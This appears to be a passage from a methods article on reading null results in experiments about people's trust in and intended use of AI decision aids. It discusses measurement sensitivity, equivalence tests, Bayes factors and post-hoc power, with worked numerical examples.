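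Kim and colleagues had enough participants to easily detect the effect of the adviser's error, but too few to establish whether AI involvement softened that effect, which is an interaction. The drop after the error was 1.36 points smaller with automatic monitoring than with the adviser alone. This was the largest of three such differences, and after adjusting for that selection, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.8 points. Automatic monitoring may therefore have made no difference or prevented most of the drop.

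### Could the question register a change?

A single question about future use gives noisy answers, which lower the observed d. Rounding answers to whole numbers is a much smaller problem. It reduces d by only about 2% when answers are spread over several points of a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4. Vague wording does more harm than rounding. Dorsch and Deroy asked participants whether they would start or continue using driving AI, which are quite different decisions.

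Researchers can check for noise by asking the same people again later or by asking several questions about the same intention. They can also include a condition that should clearly change the answer, such as an aid that fails repeatedly. If the answer doesn't change, the question is probably too insensitive to detect a change in intention. The visible errors in Kim and colleagues' study served as this kind of check, so an insensitive question probably doesn't explain their null result on AI involvement.

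Answers bunched at the end of the scale can also hide a change in intentions. Kim and colleagues' participants gave the error-free adviser an average rating of about 6.1 out of 7, so AI involvement had little room to raise it. If people's underlying intentions averaged 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4, but nobody could answer above 7, a half-point rise in those intentions would raise the average answer by only about 0.3.

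Bunching has less effect on statistical power than this suggests, because it also narrows the spread of answers. In the example, d falls from 0.36 to about 0.32, so researchers need roughly a quarter more participants for the same power. Reporting how many participants chose the highest answer would reveal the problem. In a new study, researchers could ask about a harder case or use a percentage scale.

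### Did people notice and believe the change?

A condition can leave stated intentions unchanged because it barely differs from the alternative. "Trustworthy" and "reliable" both describe a car's software favourably, and few people would avoid the car because they read the second word instead of the first. Adding a group that saw no label, or one that read about a known fault, would have shown whether any description could change intentions.

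Participants did take in some of the description. Those who read about trustworthy AI agreed more that such systems care about people's well-being (p = .003). But their description said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so they may have repeated what they had read. They also rated the technology as easier to learn (p = .048), but this difference would not remain significant after correction for the eight ratings in the questionnaire.

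The effect on perceived care was larger than the effect on intention, and the difference would be significant (p of about .01) even if the two ratings were uncorrelated. People are therefore unlikely to have ignored the text altogether. More probably, the text changed a belief that mattered little to their decision to use the technology.

In the concept bottleneck studies, more than a third of the people who could correct the model's features never did so (31 of 87 in the first study and 30 of 86 in the second). If an option like this changes opinions by d = 0.5 among the 64% who use it and has no effect on the others, the average effect is about d = 0.32. Detecting that takes nearly two and a half times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.5.

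The researchers repeated the trust analysis without the people who never corrected a feature. In both studies, the remaining participants agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than did participants who saw only predictions. Correcting the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it. However, leaving people out after random assignment makes the groups less comparable, because those who use an optional feature may be more critical or more attentive to begin with. It is safer to compare everyone as assigned and, if the feature can't affect people who don't use it, divide the average effect by the share who do.

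Researchers can check whether people noticed a condition by asking them to describe the aid they used. They can check whether people believed it by asking how accurate they thought the aid was, which may differ from what the instructions told them. It is best to ask these questions after the intention question, because asking them earlier could draw attention to a detail that people would otherwise have missed.

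### What did people compare the aid with?

In most of these experiments, each person saw only one version of the aid. They had to decide for themselves what counted as "likely" or "reliable", and people who saw different versions may have used different standards.

In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum gave an extreme example of this problem. He asked one group to rate how large the number 9 was on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221 on the same scale. The average rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. He attributed this to people comparing 9 with other one-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers.

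Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, dispute that explanation. They conclude that the result came from the 1–10 response scale and the instructions, not from the different comparisons that the two numbers brought to mind. Birnbaum's result is therefore weak evidence that people judge each aid by the standards of its own kind, but it is still a good reason to distrust ratings on a scale whose points have no fixed meaning.

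People may judge different decision aids by different standards, which could hide a real difference between them. A manager might rate a chatbot highly "for a chatbot" and a dashboard highly "for a dashboard", but clearly prefer one if both were available. Researchers could test this by showing some people both versions and others only one. If a difference appears only among people who see both, the lack of a common reference point is a plausible explanation for the original null result.

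Showing people both versions can cause carry-over effects. People may also notice a difference they would never think about in daily life, or guess what the researchers hope to find. But seeing only one version is also a context that can affect their answers, as Greenwald pointed out in *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976).

The better design depends on the decision researchers want to predict. A company choosing between two systems will compare them, while an employee who is given one usually won't. If people judge only one version, researchers can give them a common standard by asking in what percentage of cases they would follow its advice, or whether they would rather use it than work alone.

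### Had people already made up their minds?

Dorsch and Deroy suggest that their participants may have decided before the study whether to use driving AI. A paragraph about AI guidelines gives someone who uses parking assistance every day little reason to reconsider.

Existing attitudes do predict intentions. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, gave 804 people conflicting investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. People with a favourable attitude to either source were more willing to follow that source. People more willing to take risks were also more willing to follow either source. The researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, so other differences between people may explain part of these results.

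In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, 285 Americans each rated four pieces of financial advice. People whose general trust in AI was one standard deviation higher rated their intention to rely on the advice 0.23 standard deviations higher. Labelling advice as coming from an expert, rather than leaving it unlabelled, raised intended reliance by a similar 0.21 standard deviations. The advice, its label, the decision and people's familiarity with it accounted for 15% of the variation in intended reliance, and stable differences between participants accounted for about another 21%.

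But intentions can change even when they are strongly linked to attitudes. If a better aid raised everyone's intention to use it by one point, enthusiasts would still be more willing to use it than sceptics, and the correlation would be unchanged. The expert label had an effect even though prior trust in AI also mattered.

Researchers can test whether people had already made up their minds by asking for their intentions before and after they learn about the aid, then checking whether the condition has more effect on people who were unsure or had never used anything similar. Dorsch and Deroy recorded their participants' experience with driving AI and published their data, so other researchers could look for this pattern, though comparing subgroups requires a much larger sample than the main test.

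Asking beforehand also increases power, but people may try to be consistent with their first answer, which could itself hide a change.

### Did two effects cancel each other out?

A condition may give people one reason to rely on an aid more and another to rely on it less. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a possible example, presented the same recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community. People found the community style clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI style, and they worried less about harm. But they also thought its source knew less and acknowledged risks less well.

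Each of these four judgements was related to people's ratings of the advice's overall quality. Multiplying each difference by the strength of that relationship gives a gain of about 0.08 standard deviations from clarity and safety, and a loss of about 0.10 from the other two. These almost cancel out, and trust in the two styles did not differ significantly. People gave all these ratings together, so the calculation isn't proof that one judgement caused another, but it illustrates how several real differences could offset each other and produce a null result.

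The managers' results may have a similar explanation. Those who used the chatbot reported considerably less mental effort, so they noticed a difference between the systems. But a chatbot's answer shows less of the underlying data than a dashboard does. Before the study, the researchers declined to predict which system managers would rely on more, because they expected ease of use to increase reliance on one and ease of checking to increase reliance on the other. They could separate these influences by comparing a chatbot that displays its evidence with one that doesn't.

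Opposite effects on different people can also cancel out. If a change raises intentions by one point in half of the participants and lowers them by one point in the other half, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises, for example from 1.4 to about 1.7. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of answers as well as the averages. In Kim and colleagues' groups without AI, the standard deviation was 1.18 when the adviser made no error and 1.86 when the adviser made one. Some people may have forgiven the error more readily than others, although answers bunching near the top of the scale probably also narrowed the spread in the error-free group.

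### How to read a null result

When a study finds no difference despite a large sample, a condition that participants can notice and a question that can detect small changes, the simplest explanation is that the condition has little or no effect. Researchers can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero.

Consider two studies that measure intention on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.4. Both find a difference of 0.1 points between two versions of an aid, and neither difference is significant. One study has 67 people per group, the other 500:

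| | 67 per group | 500 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | −0.38 to 0.58 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| Equivalence test with bounds of ±0.3 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Bayes factor for no effect, wide prior | About 5 | About 7.5 |
| Bayes factor for no effect, narrow prior | About 2 | About 2.5 |
| Power computed from the observed effect | 7% | 20% |

The smaller study is largely inconclusive because its interval includes both a rise of more than half a point, which many designers would welcome, and a fall of more than a third of a point. The larger study's interval excludes rises and falls of those sizes.

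An *equivalence test* checks whether the data are incompatible with an effect large enough to matter, whereas the usual test checks whether they are incompatible with no effect. Researchers first choose bounds, here 0.3 points in either direction, beyond which an effect counts as large enough to matter. They then run a one-sided test against each bound and conclude that the effect lies within the bounds only if both tests are significant.

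In the larger study, the standard error is 0.089 points. The observed difference of 0.1 is 2.3 standard errors below the upper bound and 4.5 above the lower one. Both distances exceed the required 1.65, so the test succeeds. Researchers can get the same answer by checking that a 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds. Here it runs from −0.05 to 0.25. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate in one direction.

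With 67 people per group, the standard error is 0.24 points. Even an observed difference of zero would be only 1.2 standard errors from each bound, so this study could not have passed the test. A study needs about 375 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero.

An effect can also be statistically significant and equivalent to zero for practical purposes. With 5,000 people per group, a difference of 0.1 would be highly significant and still well within the equivalence bounds.

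### How to choose the bounds

The conclusion depends heavily on the bounds. The smaller study's 90% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.50, so it fails the equivalence test with bounds of ±0.3 but would pass with bounds of ±0.6. Researchers therefore need to choose the bounds before they see the results and explain why an effect within them would not matter.

Researchers could work out what effect on intentions to look for by starting from the change in behaviour that matters. The airport's managers cared about a change of 5 percentage points in the share of marked bags that screeners open, which is a d of 0.25. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined, behaviour changed by a little more than half as much as intentions. At that ratio, a d of 0.25 for behaviour corresponds to a d of about 0.46 for intentions, or 0.64 points on the scale in the example.

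By this reasoning, bounds of ±0.3 would be stricter than necessary. But the ratio is an average from other kinds of behaviour and could be quite different for a new scanner. If intentions and behaviour changed equally, the bounds would have to be about ±0.35. A cautious researcher would choose the narrower bounds or, better, ask screeners for a percentage and use the managers' 5 points directly as the bounds.

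The label study's 90% interval for intention runs from a d of about −0.20 to 0.10. This falls just within the example's equivalence bounds of ±0.3 points, which correspond to a d of ±0.21. However, Dorsch and Deroy did not set these bounds in advance, so this is only a rough indication that the choice of label matters little for intentions.

### What a Bayes factor adds

A Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent, which an ordinary p value cannot. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data were five times as probable under the hypothesis of no effect as under the alternative. It does not mean that the absence of an effect is five times as probable as its presence, because that ratio also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

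The alternative hypothesis has to include a *prior*, which specifies how probable each size of effect is, and the result can depend considerably on this choice. The wide prior in the table is a common default for comparing two groups, and gives a 50% chance that the true d is larger than about 0.7 in either direction. The narrow prior gives a 50% chance that it is larger than 0.2.

With 67 people per group, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is about 5 with the wide prior and about 2 with the narrow one. The wide prior assigns much of its probability to large effects, which fit the data poorly, so the hypothesis of no effect fits much better by comparison. The narrow prior predicts small effects, which a study of this size can hardly distinguish from zero. Since many effects in this field have a d of 0.2 or 0.3, the narrow prior is often more relevant. Researchers should report results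 for several priors so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the prior.

Kim and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for their null results on AI involvement, using a default prior. The factors were between 3.7 and 6.7 against an effect of the type of AI involvement on trust, and between 3.6 and 14.5 against the type changing how errors affected trust. But these figures cover only trust ratings from the groups with AI support. They don't cover the stated likelihood of using the adviser again, or the group without AI, where that likelihood had fallen most. They are therefore not evidence against the possibility that having any AI support reduced the effect of the adviser's mistake on people's intention to use the adviser again.

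### Why power computed afterwards is no help

After a null result, some researchers calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect equalled the observed one. This adds no information, because for a given test the calculated power depends only on the p value. A p value of .05 corresponds to a power of about 50%, and higher p values correspond to lower power. Any non-significant result will therefore seem to come from an underpowered study.

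The calculation can also mislead readers into finding a null result more convincing when this kind of power is high. Among null results, this power is highest when the p value is just above .05, where the data fit the absence of an effect least well. In the example, it is only 20% for the larger study, even though that study rules out every difference that matters.

Power is informative when researchers calculate it for an effect they chose without looking at the result. The smaller study had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.68 points, and the larger one had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.25 points. After the data are collected, the confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects remain plausible.

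### Behaviour can change when intentions do not

Even a convincing null result on intentions would not show that behaviour had stayed the same, because a change to an aid can affect what people do without affecting what they plan. If a new display lets screeners check a marked bag in half the time, they may open more of the marked bags on a busy day, even though they always meant to open all of them. People may also state their intentions before experiencing the change. A faster chatbot, for example, might not alter their plans until they have used it.

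The first concept bottleneck study suggests that behaviour can differ between conditions even when trust does not. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw only its prediction accepted the wrong answer in 45% of cases, compared with 32% for people who also saw the detected features (p = .047). The features may have helped people notice the model's errors. The evidence is limited, because the difference was barely significant and did not appear in the second study. The researchers also did not test whether behaviour had changed more than trust.

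Accurate answers to a question about overall reliance can stay the same even when a condition changes which recommendations people follow. For example, a person might receive ten recommendations, eight of them right, and say they will follow seven. With one version of the aid, they follow five right recommendations and both wrong ones. With another, they follow seven right ones and neither wrong one. Their forecast is correct both times, but they follow bad advice only with the first version.
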